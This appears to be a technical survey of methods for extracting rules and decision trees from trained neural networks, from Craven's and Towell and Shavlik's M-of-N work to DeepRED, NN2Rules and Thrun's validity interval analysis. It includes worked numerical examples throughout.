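# Extracting rules and decision trees from trained neural networks, from Thrun's 1994 method to policy extraction

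## Networks, policies, decision trees and extracted rules

Rule extraction means restating a trained neural network's behavior as if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can read. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. They reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline as interest in neural networks fell, and a revival in recent years. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, wanted people to be able to check systems trusted with tasks such as medical diagnosis, and to find relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. Since 2018, some researchers have also extracted trees to control a game player or a robot in place of the network, because they can check the tree formally.

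### What a network stores

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, in which simple units stand in layers and numbers pass in one direction only. The input layer holds the facts of the case (a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel), the output layer gives the answer, and the units in between are hidden units. Every unit after the input layer does the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through an activation function f. The result is the unit's activation:

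activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias)

In the networks of the 1990s, the activation function f was usually a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any total t to a value between 0 and 1. A large positive total gives an output near 1 and a large negative total gives one near 0, so the unit can be treated as on or off. Many current networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output has no upper limit, so a unit that is "on" can have many different values. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the known answers.

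What a neural network has learned is stored in its weights and biases, and even a small network has many of them. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) extracted rules from medical classifiers with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 ReLU units, and two outputs. With ten inputs, such a network has 914 weights and biases.

Craven also blamed distributed representations, which are a worse problem than the count. In a distributed representation, a meaningful feature corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. For example, a network might sort animals using two hidden units, with both on for birds, only the first for fish, only the second for insects, and neither for mammals. A correct rule for the first unit would be "bird or fish", which is no use to a zoologist because only the two units together identify a bird.

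Some single units can be interpreted on their own. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a network of 25 million parameters trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They fitted a small decision tree to each of the 2,048 units in one layer. For 913 of them (45%), the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the unit's activation. The share is probably lower in networks in general, because Othello has crisp rules and this was one of the layers where rule-like units were most common.

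### Rules, lists and trees

An if-then rule links one or more conditions to an answer, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has high blood pressure, then refer." An unordered set of such rules can leave some cases with no answer and give others two. An if-then-else list avoids both problems by ordering the rules. The first rule whose conditions hold gives the answer, and a final "else" covers the remaining cases. Kodavanti and colleagues end their rule sets with a default set to the most common class, so the other rules describe the exceptions.

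In a decision tree, each internal node tests the input, each branch leads to another node or to a leaf, and each leaf gives an answer. Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule, with the tests along the way as its conditions. Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, gives a tree with three paths: if A and B are both yes, then class 1; if A is yes and B is no, then class 1; if A is no, then class 2. Converting paths to rules is mechanical and can leave unnecessary conditions. Here B makes no difference, so the first two rules reduce to "if A is yes, then class 1".

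### Five inputs, three rules

Craven defined the task as producing a description of a trained network that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". His example is about as small as a network can be. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a single output unit that gives 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold term of −9 plays the part of the bias. Three rules describe when the output is 1:

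- if x1 and x2 and x3, then 1
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then 1
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then 1

Take the middle rule. With x1 and x2 true and x5 false, the total so far is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open, and between them they add at least 0 and at most 4. The total therefore lies between 1 and 5, always above zero, and the rule is valid. (The thesis prints the upper limit for x3 and x4 as 6; Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), give the correct 4.)

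The rule also needs all of its conditions. Without the condition on x5, the total can fall to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. Without the one on x2, it can fall to 6 − 9 = −3, and without the one on x1, to 4 − 9 = −5. In each case, some input meets the remaining conditions but still gets a 0.

Of the 32 possible inputs, 8 produce a 1, and the three rules pick out exactly those 8. A different rule language says the same thing more briefly: x1, together with at least two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5". The second part is an M-of-N condition, which holds when at least M of its N parts hold. A decision tree for the same network takes six tests:

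```
if not x1: 0
else if x2:
    if x3: 1
    else: if x5: 0, else 1
else:
    if not x3: 0
    else: if x5: 0, else 1
```

Three of the tree's seven leaves output 1. Two of the paths to them are longer than the matching rules, because rules can overlap but paths in a tree cannot.

A tree-learning program finds such a tree by choosing, at each node, the test that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. The usual measure is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, where p is the share of cases with that answer. For the 32 inputs, of which 8 have the answer one and 24 have the answer zero, the entropy is 0.81 bits. Testing x1 determines the answer for half the cases and leaves the other half evenly divided, for an average of 0.5 bits. Testing x2, x3 or x5 first would leave 0.75 bits, and testing x4 would leave 0.81. The program therefore puts x1 at the top and repeats the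 calculation on each branch.

Checking every case is easy when there are only 32. But each yes-or-no input can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules of this kind. Craven's network has 243 possible rules, and a network with thirty inputs has more than 200 trillion. With continuous inputs, no finite table can list every case. Extracting rules from realistic networks therefore usually involves some loss, and researchers need ways to report how much.

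### Measuring a set of rules

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network. The two can differ when the network makes mistakes. Suppose that in Craven's example the correct output is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both true. The network is then wrong on 4 of the 32 inputs. The three extracted rules match the network on every input, including those 4, so their fidelity is 100% and their accuracy is 87.5%. The single rule "if x1 and x2 then 1, else 0" has 100% accuracy and 87.5% fidelity. It is better for getting correct answers but useless for finding the network's mistakes, because it misdescribes the network on exactly those 4 inputs.

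The accuracy of the extracted rules can differ from the network's by no more than the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so high fidelity limits the gap. On heart-disease data, Craven's extracted trees agreed with their networks on 96.0% of test cases. The trees classified 83.2% of cases correctly, compared with 84.5% for the networks.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Craven used real cases held back from both training and extraction, so common kinds of patient counted for more than rare ones. This is sensible for studying how the network behaves in ordinary use, but it gives weak evidence about unusual inputs, where the rules and the network may disagree without changing the figure much. A sound rule gives a stronger guarantee because it has been proved to agree with the network on every input it covers.

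Sound rules can still have low coverage. Coverage is the share of the input space to which at least one rule applies. (El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it completeness and count it over examples.) Craven's three rules are sound but cover only 8 of 32 inputs, or 25%. Adding "else 0" raises coverage to 100%. This addition is correct here, but in a larger network it would have to be proved separately.

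The remaining criterion is comprehensibility, which nearly everyone measures by size. Kodavanti and colleagues count the total conditions across all the rules as a proxy for explainability. Craven counted the internal nodes of a tree and, separately, the references to input features in its tests, so that an M-of-N test on five features is one node but five references. The choice of count matters a good deal, because his extracted trees for recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence, averaged 11.7 internal nodes, which sounds readable, but 105.5 feature references, which does not. Neither count directly measures how well a reader understands the tree.

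### Inside the network or outside it

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), created the classification that the field still uses. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, it sorts methods by the form of their rules, how much of the network's internal structure they use ("translucency"), whether they need a special network or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it takes to extract them. Later surveys have mostly used translucency.

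Unit-by-unit extraction, which the survey calls decompositional, writes rules for each hidden and output unit and then joins them. If the output is on when hidden unit h1 or h2 is on, h1 is on when x1 and x2 hold, and h2 is on when x5 holds, then substitution gives "if x1 and x2, or if x5, then 1". Whole-network extraction links inputs directly to outputs. The survey calls it pedagogical when it works only by feeding in inputs and recording the outputs. Methods that mix unit-by-unit and whole-network extraction are eclectic. Some methods fit these labels badly. For example, Iqbal classifies Thrun's procedure as pedagogical, although it computes with the network's weights.

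### Networks that choose actions

The networks described so far sort cases into classes. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts repeatedly and learns from the results. At each step it is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. In the video game Pong, the state includes the positions of the ball and paddles, the actions move the paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. A policy is a function that picks an action in each state. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

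One can get a policy from a Q-function by always taking the action with the highest value. A policy alone is not enough to recover the Q-function, and some training methods produce a policy without one. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes one such case, in which the researchers had to use a rough substitute for the missing Q-values.

Q-values matter for extraction because they show how much worse the tree's action is than the network's when the two disagree. When the ball is at the far end of the court, "up" might be worth 0.62 and "down" 0.61, so a tree that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.9 and −0.8. Plain fidelity counts both errors equally, so a tree could match the network in 99% of states and still lose most of its games if the remaining 1% are critical states like the second.

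### What the rules are supposed to be

Researchers disagree about how the rules should relate to the network, and this causes much of their disagreement over results. One long-standing view is that the network's units already contain the rules, which only need to be read off. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) takes this view furthest, with networks built so that, under certain conditions, a logical formula describes them exactly. Craven objected to specially built networks in general, because if an ordinary network learns the problem better, explaining the special one leaves the better network unexplained.

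In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracted rules without requiring a special architecture or training procedure, and required proof that each rule holds for the network as a whole. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented Trepan, a program that uses a network's outputs to learn a decision tree that approximates the network. Fidelity measures how closely the tree matches the network. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, also trains a tree to imitate a network, but the tree then replaces the network, so fidelity matters less than how well the tree performs and what can be proved about it.

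Iqbal questioned the need for the network, asking why one should learn a tree from a network that is itself not fully accurate when the training data are available. The usual reply is that on some problems networks generalise better than trees grown from the same data, and that a tree copied from a network may keep part of this advantage. Kodavanti and colleagues found some support for this. Rules they evolved to match a network often did better than rules evolved on the original data. They suggest this is probably because the network's outputs are more regular than the raw labels.

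## Reading a network one unit at a time

If a unit and its inputs are always either on or off, a finite set of if-then rules can describe the unit exactly. Together, the rules for all the hidden and output units describe the whole network. Each search covers only one unit's incoming weights, so it is much smaller than a search over everything the network might do. The rules also keep the intermediate steps. If a hidden unit detects a binding site on a strand of DNA, the binding site appears in the rules, whereas a list linking inputs directly to outputs would leave it out.

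The argument depends on each unit being either on or off. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.993 when its total input is 5 and 0.007 when it is −5, so rounding these to 1 and 0 introduces little error. When the total is 0.5, the output is 0.62, and rounding that to 1 misstates what the next layer receives. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, did not think the assumption very restrictive, because a steeper sigmoid pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. Multiplying the total by 5 before applying the sigmoid, for example, raises the output from 0.62 to 0.92.

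### Searching the weights of one unit

A search over a whole network has to consider 3ⁿ rules for n yes-or-no inputs, because each input can appear plain, negated, or not at all. It needs both forms because an input that acts through several hidden units may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others. Within one unit, each input has a single weight. As long as activations are never negative, a positive weight can only raise the unit's total and a negative weight can only lower it. A rule for when the unit is on therefore never needs "not x" if x has a positive weight, or "x" if x has a negative one. Each input appears in its one useful form or not at all, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates, or 32 instead of 243 in Craven's five-input example.

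The sizes of the weights also help limit the search. In that example the weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and the bias is −9, so the lowest possible total is −13, with x5 true and everything else false. Requiring x1 adds 6 to this minimum, and requiring x2, x3 or "not x5" adds 4 each. A rule is valid when its conditions add more than 13. The best single condition adds 6 and the best pair adds 10, so two checks are enough to discard every rule with one or two conditions. With three conditions, x1 and any two of those that add 4 reach 14, which gives Craven's three rules, while the three that add 4 reach only 12 without x1. Craven credits Sethi and Yoo with ordering the search by weight, and notes that the number of candidates can still grow exponentially.

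Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, searched for confirming rules, which guarantee that a unit is on, and disconfirming rules, which guarantee that it is off. He applied the method to detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Gallant developed a similar search. According to Craven, both kept the search manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule. A unit with thirty inputs has about a billion candidate rules, but only 31,931 of them have four conditions or fewer. With that limit, the search misses any unit that needs five weak signals together, because no rule of four conditions is valid for it.

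A successful search can also return too many rules. Saito and Nakano ran a related search that went directly from inputs to outputs. They allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

### Counting conditions instead of listing them

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these rules were repetitive. If a unit turns on whenever any three of four equally weighted conditions hold, a conjunctive search returns four separate rules, where a single M-of-N rule would do. The saving is much larger for "exactly two of these six features", which takes either 15 rules of six conditions each or one rule requiring at least two of the features and not at least three.

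Their method finds such rules by treating similar weights as interchangeable. For example, a unit might have seven positive weights (6.2, 6.1, 6.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0) and turn on when its weighted inputs total more than 11, a threshold equal to its bias with the sign reversed. The first step repeatedly merges the closest weights into groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other, which here leaves a group of three and a group of four. The second step replaces each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1.

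The third step drops groups of weights that cannot affect whether the unit turns on. The four small weights add at most 4.4. If only one large input is on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, and the unit stays off. If two are on, the total is at least 12.2, and the unit turns on even without the small weights. The small group is therefore dropped. A second, looser test removes groups that could affect the unit in principle but never do on the training cases. The program sets a group's contribution to zero for each case in turn and drops the group if the unit never switches.

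These changes can shift the point at which a unit turns on, so the fourth step retrains the biases, holding the weights fixed and using a steeper sigmoid. This unit needs no adjustment. The fifth step writes the unit as a rule, "on if 6.1 × (number of the three inputs that are on) > 11", and the sixth simplifies it to "at least 2 of the 3".

Simplification can produce several rules when two groups remain. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 times the number true among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number true among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules, which require at least this many to be true: two of the first group; one of the first and two of the second; or all three of the second. Writing the same conditions as plain conjunctions would take 19 rules. If simplifying would produce more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum.

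The method is fast because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit instead of exponentially. But the rules exactly describe the altered network, with its averaged weights and refitted biases, so one has to measure how well they describe the original.

### Starting from rules, and the DNA experiments

Grouping works only if the weights fall into groups, and an ordinary network starts training from random weights. Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by using a program called KBANN to build their networks from existing rules. Each conclusion in the rule set becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link to it with a weight of about 4, or −4 if the condition is negated. Extra links with weights near zero let training add conditions that the experts missed. The weights start out in clusters and mostly stay there. The units also start out with names,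 which the extracted rules can reuse as long as training does not change what the units respond to. In the networks that Towell and Shavlik examined, it usually did not.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. The first was recognising promoters, the sites where a protein binds to DNA to start the expression of a gene. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long, so the network had 228 inputs (four per position, one for each possible nucleotide). The second was finding splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein, in 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides. The starting rules came from the biological literature and classified poorly. The promoter rules recognised no promoters, so they were right on 50% of the cases, and the splice-junction rules were right on 61%. Towell and Shavlik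 ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, holding back each tenth of the data in turn for testing.

On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate on new sequences as the networks they came from. They were significantly more accurate than rules from a conjunctive search or from three programs that learned or revised rules without a network. On splice junctions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the M-of-N rules, the networks and the two of those three programs that could handle the problem.

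The conjunctive search produced much larger rule sets than the M-of-N method, with 322 rules and 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules and 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N sets had fewer rules than the experts' originals and about as many conditions, though this count leaves out the extra rules that simplification can create. One promoter set, from a network with about 3,000 links, has nine rules, one of which applies when at least three of five named nucleotides are in place. Five of the nine remain weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik called the set "somewhat murky". They still gained some insight into promoters, because the trained network had learned to ignore the experts' conditions on the twist of the DNA helix.

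The M-of-N rules describe the network well overall but poorly where it makes mistakes. On the training cases they gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the conjunctive rules. But when the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules repeated its mistake only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik argue that dropping the small weights removes some of the network's overfitting, meaning quirks it picked up from the training cases. The rules are therefore good classifiers, sometimes better than the network, but a poor guide to its errors.

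### When a unit has no clear meaning

Thrun objected that all this relies on properties most networks lack. In an ordinary network, a hidden unit usually stands for no clear logical entity, and its activation can take any value in its range. When a concept is spread over several units, the rule for each unit is true but hard to understand, as with the "bird or fish" unit in the animal network. Graded activations make the rules false. Suppose an output unit has a weight of 4 from each of two hidden units and a threshold of 5. If the hidden units are treated as simply on or off, the rule is that both must be on for the output to be on. But if both activations are 0.6, the total is 4.8 and the output is off, even though both hidden units round to "on". If they are 1.0 and 0.4, the total is 5.6 and the output is on, even though one of them rounds to "off".

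Craven describes several attempts to train networks so that the assumption holds. Blasig added a penalty during training that pushed weights towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit translated directly into one rule. Setiono and Liu pruned weights, grouped each hidden unit's activations into a few discrete levels, and retrained the network to make up for the rounding. They got concise rules, but only from networks with few hidden units. Thrun argued that requiring specially built networks would exclude most of those already in use and discourage distributed representations, which many researchers credit with helping networks generalise.

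Craven tested how much special preparation the M-of-N method needs. He trained ordinary networks with at most 20 hidden units, using a penalty that encourages weights to cluster, and then applied the method to them. The tasks were promoter recognition and NETtalk, an English pronunciation problem.

| | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| M-of-N rule accuracy | 83.0% | 88.9% |
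| Accuracy of rules learned directly from the data | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| Number of M-of-N rules | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Conditions in those rules | 661.9 | 119.6 |

When he left the penalty out, the results for promoters were essentially the same, and the NETtalk rules were equally accurate but had about 108 more conditions. So the method does not require a network built from rules, or even special training. But the rules become harder to read, since those for NETtalk average 38 conditions each and describe units that nobody has named.

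To avoid extracting false rules, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proposed a method meant to be sound, so that no rule contradicts the network on an input the rule covers. They found that the extracted rules could reach very high fidelity on traditional examples and real-world problems. Soundness addresses the errors caused by graded activations, but it doesn't make distributed representations easier to interpret.

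### More than one hidden layer

Depth makes errors worse because a rule that misdescribes a unit in one layer carries its errors into the rules for the next. Thrun warned in 1994 that approximate methods could suffer from cumulative errors in deep networks. In *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke found no earlier algorithm explicitly tested on networks with several hidden layers, and wrote one called DeepRED.

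DeepRED records the activation of every unit on the training cases and works backward from the output. It first grows a decision tree that predicts the output from the activations in the last hidden layer. The tree-learning program chooses the cut-off for each test, such as "h2 > 0.37", which relaxes the assumption that units are either on or off. For each test, DeepRED grows another tree that predicts whether the test is true from the activations one layer closer to the input. When the trees reach the input, it substitutes the rules from the trees into one another layer by layer, deleting contradictions and redundant conditions.

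The most impressive result came from a network with eight yes-or-no inputs and five hidden layers that tells whether an odd number of inputs are on. DeepRED saw 150 of the 256 possible inputs and produced rules that matched the network on all the others. A tree learned from the network's answers alone did no better than chance on inputs it had not seen. The network computes its answer pair by pair, so DeepRED needed to see only the four combinations of each pair. This is good evidence that a network can contain structure that is hard to find from its answers. However, Zilke had set the weights by hand, because training a network on this problem is difficult, so every unit had a clear logical role, whereas Thrun's objection concerns networks in which not every unit does.

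DeepRED had mixed results on the four trained networks, which all had two hidden layers, the largest with 40 and 30 units. On one artificial problem it reached about 93% fidelity with four rules and 12 conditions, while a tree learned from the network's outputs needed 35 rules and 265 conditions for 92%. The tree did better on another artificial problem. For a network that separated handwritten zeros from other digits, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of ten and five units, DeepRED needed 120,426 conditions to reach 94% fidelity, while the tree needed eight. Across all five networks, 65 of 141 runs (46%) exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Every memory failure happened while the program was merging the layers' rules, whose number can grow exponentially. Removing unimportant inputs first often helped, and DeepRED could not process the digit network without this step.

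The switch from sigmoids to ReLU units created another difficulty, since an active ReLU unit has no fixed "on" value. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, solved it by attaching a formula to each rule. Under any given set of conditions a ReLU unit is either zero or a plain weighted sum of the network's inputs, so their program records which formula holds under which conditions and passes both on to the next layer. (The same property allows exact conversion of ReLU networks into decision trees.)

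In one example, a network classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Its two hidden units both output 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is "ripe" when the two values add up to at least 1, so the network is equivalent to the rule "ripe if red and not small".

Lal and Mithal then extracted rules from networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, trained on four public datasets. They converted all the inputs to categories, so each network has a finite number of possible inputs, and the rules agree with the network on all of them.

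| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive cases in training data | Rules for a positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 |

The income network has only 277 weights and biases, but its exact description takes 12,802 rules, about seven times as many as listing every distinct positive case in the training data would take. The description is this long partly because the program always tests the features in the same order, which splits some general rules into several narrow ones. Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training case cuts the list to 553 and still gives 99.2% fidelity on test data. The same shortcut works less well for finding the network's mistakes. On the nursery data, it leaves 242 rules with 98.5% fidelity overall,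 but only 53.1% on the test cases that the network got wrong.

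## Thrun's method of proving that a rule holds for the whole network

Thrun dealt with distributed representations by writing no rules for hidden units. His program generates a rule that links the inputs directly to a class. It then uses the network's weights to try to prove that the network assigns every input covered by the rule to that class, and it keeps the rule only if the proof succeeds. Hidden units are used only in the calculation, so they do not need to have a clear meaning or activations close to 0 or 1.

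Running the network on a few inputs cannot prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. As Craven describes it, Saito and Nakano's search tested each candidate rule with two runs. In the first, the search turned on only the inputs that the rule requires to be true, and the network had to give the class. In the second, it also turned on the inputs that the rule requires to be false, and the network had to stop giving the class. Suppose the network gives the class only when x1 is on and x2, x3 and x4 are all off, but the search allows at most two negated conditions. The method can then accept "if x1 and not x2 and not x3", which is wrong whenever x4 is on.

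### Gallant's forward test

Gallant's test never accepts a false rule, because it works with ranges instead of single inputs. An input that the rule mentions gets the value or range that the rule specifies, and every other input gets its full range, usually 0 to 1. The program then works out the lowest and highest total that each hidden unit could receive:

lowest total = bias + (positive weights × lower ends) + (negative weights × upper ends)

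To get the highest total, the program swaps the lower and upper ends. Since the sigmoid always increases, applying it to the lowest and highest totals gives the range of the unit's activation. The program repeats the calculation layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the whole output range lies on the correct side of the cut-off, the rule holds for every input it covers.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x1 and x2, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, h1 = s(10x1 − 5) and h2 = s(10x2 − 5), where s is the sigmoid. It outputs "class C" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. To test the rule "if both inputs are at least 0.8, then C", we calculate the lowest value h1 + h2 can take under that condition. The total input to each hidden unit is at least 10 × 0.8 − 5 = 3, so each activation is at least s(3) ≈ 0.953 and their sum is at least about 1.905. This exceeds 1.5, so the rule holds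 for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers.

If the rule's lower bound on each input is 0.6 instead of 0.8, each activation can be as low as s(1) = 0.731 and the sum as low as 1.462. The proof fails, and the rule is false, since the network does not output C when both inputs are 0.6. The rule becomes true at about 0.61, where the proof also succeeds.

The test is exact in this case because each hidden unit has its own input, so both can reach their lowest values together. Now consider a network with a single input x and hidden units h1 = s(10x − 5) and h2 = s(5 − 10x), which assigns an input to class C if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.9. Since h2 always equals 1 − h1, the sum is always 1 and every input is in C. But with x anywhere between 0 and 1, each unit taken alone ranges from 0.007 to 0.993, so Gallant's test puts the sum between 0.013 and 1.987. The low end is impossible because x would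 have to be 0 for one unit and 1 for the other.

Craven attributes the weakness to the assumption that hidden units vary independently, which is unlikely to hold in most networks. The test can still prove narrower rules. In this example, it succeeds if one divides the range of x into 25 intervals of width 0.04, but that produces 25 rules where the single rule "always C" would be enough.

### Narrowing the intervals in both directions

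Thrun's procedure, validity interval analysis, also attaches an interval to the activation of each unit. Gallant derives his intervals from the inputs alone, but Thrun's procedure can start from intervals on any units, including the outputs. It looks for a contradiction among the intervals. Thrun calls a set of intervals consistent if some input produces activations that lie inside all of them, and inconsistent otherwise.

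The main tool is linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within given limits. The sigmoid is not a weighted sum, so Thrun removes it by inverting it. An activation a corresponds to a total input of ln(a/(1 − a)), so an activation between 0.5 and 0.9 means a total between 0 and about 2.2. An activation limit of 0 or 1 becomes minus or plus infinity, so it does not restrict the total. This step works for any activation function that only increases or only decreases.

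After the inversion, one layer of weights gives a set of purely linear constraints. Write xₖ for the activation of unit k in the earlier layer and [aₖ, bₖ] for its interval. For unit i in the later layer, write [aᵢ′, bᵢ′] for the interval on its total, wᵢₖ for its weight from unit k, and θᵢ for its bias. Then:

aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ, for every unit k in the earlier layer

aᵢ′ ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + θᵢ ≤ bᵢ′, for every unit i in the later layer

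In the forward phase, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest possible total for each unit in the later layer, subject to all these constraints, and puts the results through the sigmoid to get new limits on the unit's activation. In the backward phase, it finds the lowest and highest possible xₖ for each unit in the earlier layer under the same constraints. Finding each limit takes one linear program. In a network with several layers of weights, the algorithm goes through them one at a time and repeats the whole process, so limits on the output gradually affect the inputs and vice versa.

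The program replaces a limit only when the new one is tighter, so the intervals never widen and the process must converge. A linear program rules out a value only if no combination of activations that satisfies the layer's constraints includes it, so any activations the network can produce within the original intervals also lie within the narrowed ones. If an interval becomes empty, the network cannot produce any activations within the original intervals.

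Thrun uses this to prove rules by contradiction. Suppose the network answers C when its output is above a cut-off, and the rule to be proved is "if the input lies in this box, then C", where a box is a set of intervals, one for each input. The program sets the input intervals to the box and the output interval to the range from 0 to the cut-off, which corresponds to the opposite answer. If the program finds that these intervals are inconsistent, no input in the box gets the opposite answer, so the rule is true.

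In the mirrored network, the opposite answer is h1 + h2 ≤ 0.9. The forward phase shows that each hidden unit is at least 0.007, so neither can exceed 0.893 without pushing the sum over 0.9. An activation of 0.893 corresponds to a total of 2.12. For h1 this means 10x − 5 ≤ 2.12, so x is at most 0.712, and for h2 it means 5 − 10x ≤ 2.12, so x is at least 0.288. With x confined to this range, each unit is at least 0.107, so neither can exceed 0.793, and the same steps are repeated with this new limit.

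| Pass | Highest possible h1 or h2 | Values of x still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.993 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.288 to 0.712 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.366 to 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.418 to 0.582 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.462 to 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.493 | none |

On the fifth pass, h1 requires x to be below 0.5 and h2 requires it to be above 0.5. No value of x satisfies both, so every input is in C.

The number of passes depends on how narrowly the rule holds. Each pass here lowers the limit by 0.1, the difference between the true sum of 1 and the cut-off of 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.99, the same proof would take 50 passes. *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (Maire, 2000) showed that the narrowing finishes in one run for a network with a single layer of weights. For networks with more layers, it converges exponentially on average, meaning the remaining distance typically shrinks by a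 constant factor with each pass.

When a rule is false, the intervals stop shrinking before they are empty. For the false rule "if both inputs are at least 0.6, then C", the procedure narrows both inputs to between 0.6 and 0.62 and then stops. Any exception must lie in that small square, but leftover intervals do not prove that an exception exists.

The linear programs can also use relations between inputs that separate intervals cannot express. For example, the mirrored network could have two inputs, with h1 = s(10x1 − 10x2) and h2 = s(10x2 − 10x1). h1 + h2 is still always 1, but the intervals for x1 and x2 now never narrow, because either input can have any value as long as the other is close to it. A method that tracked only one interval per input would get no further. The linear programs also include the limits on the totals, which limit the difference between x1 and x2. These limits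 narrow until the fifth pass again produces a contradiction.

Linear constraints also allow a wider range of rules. Many networks have one output unit per class and choose the class with the highest activation. Craven points out that the method can test rules about which output is highest, since "output 1 is greater than output 2" is a linear condition. M-of-N rules can also be written as linear constraints when the inputs are 0 or 1. For example, "at least two of x1, x2 and not x3" becomes x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≥ 2. The linear program also allows fractional values that the inputs never take, which can prevent it from proving a true rule but cannot make a false rule pass.

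### Finding rules to prove

Validity interval analysis only tests rules, so something else has to propose them. Thrun used two kinds of search.

One approach starts from a single case and generalises it. The network's answer for that case is trivially a true rule about one point, which is a box with no width. The program widens the box slightly, checks whether the rule still holds for the larger box, and repeats. As Zilke describes it, the program picks an input at random, widens that input's interval by a random amount, and goes back to the previous setting if the proof fails.

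The rule this method finds depends on the order in which it lowers the limits. In the first example network, where C requires h1 + h2 to exceed 1.5, the search can start from the point (0.9, 0.9). Lowering both limits at the same rate gives "both inputs at least 0.61", which covers about 15% of the input space. Lowering the limit on x1 as far as possible before changing the limit on x2 gives "x1 at least 0.51 and x2 at least 0.87", which covers about 6%. Both rules are true, and neither limit in either rule can be lowered much further, but the first rule is much more useful because it covers more of the input space.

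The other search starts with the most general rules, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C", and splits any region where it can prove neither. In the same example, neither rule holds for the whole square, but if the program cuts the square into four equal quarters, it can prove "not C" for three of them. (In the quarter where x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is not, the sum reaches at most 0.993 + 0.5 = 1.493, just short of the cut-off.) Cutting the remaining quarter into four settles only the piece where both inputs are at least 0.75. The first round of splitting therefore settles 75% of the space, and the second raises the total only to 81%. The remaining pieces all contain part of the curved boundary between the classes, and some pieces will always contain part of it, however finely the program cuts.

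With yes-or-no inputs, splitting eventually ends, because no piece can be smaller than a single case. The method then amounts to searching the possible rules from shortest to longest, which soon takes a lot of computation. Craven also notes that Thrun gave no search method for problems that mix yes-or-no inputs with continuous ones, as most medical records do.

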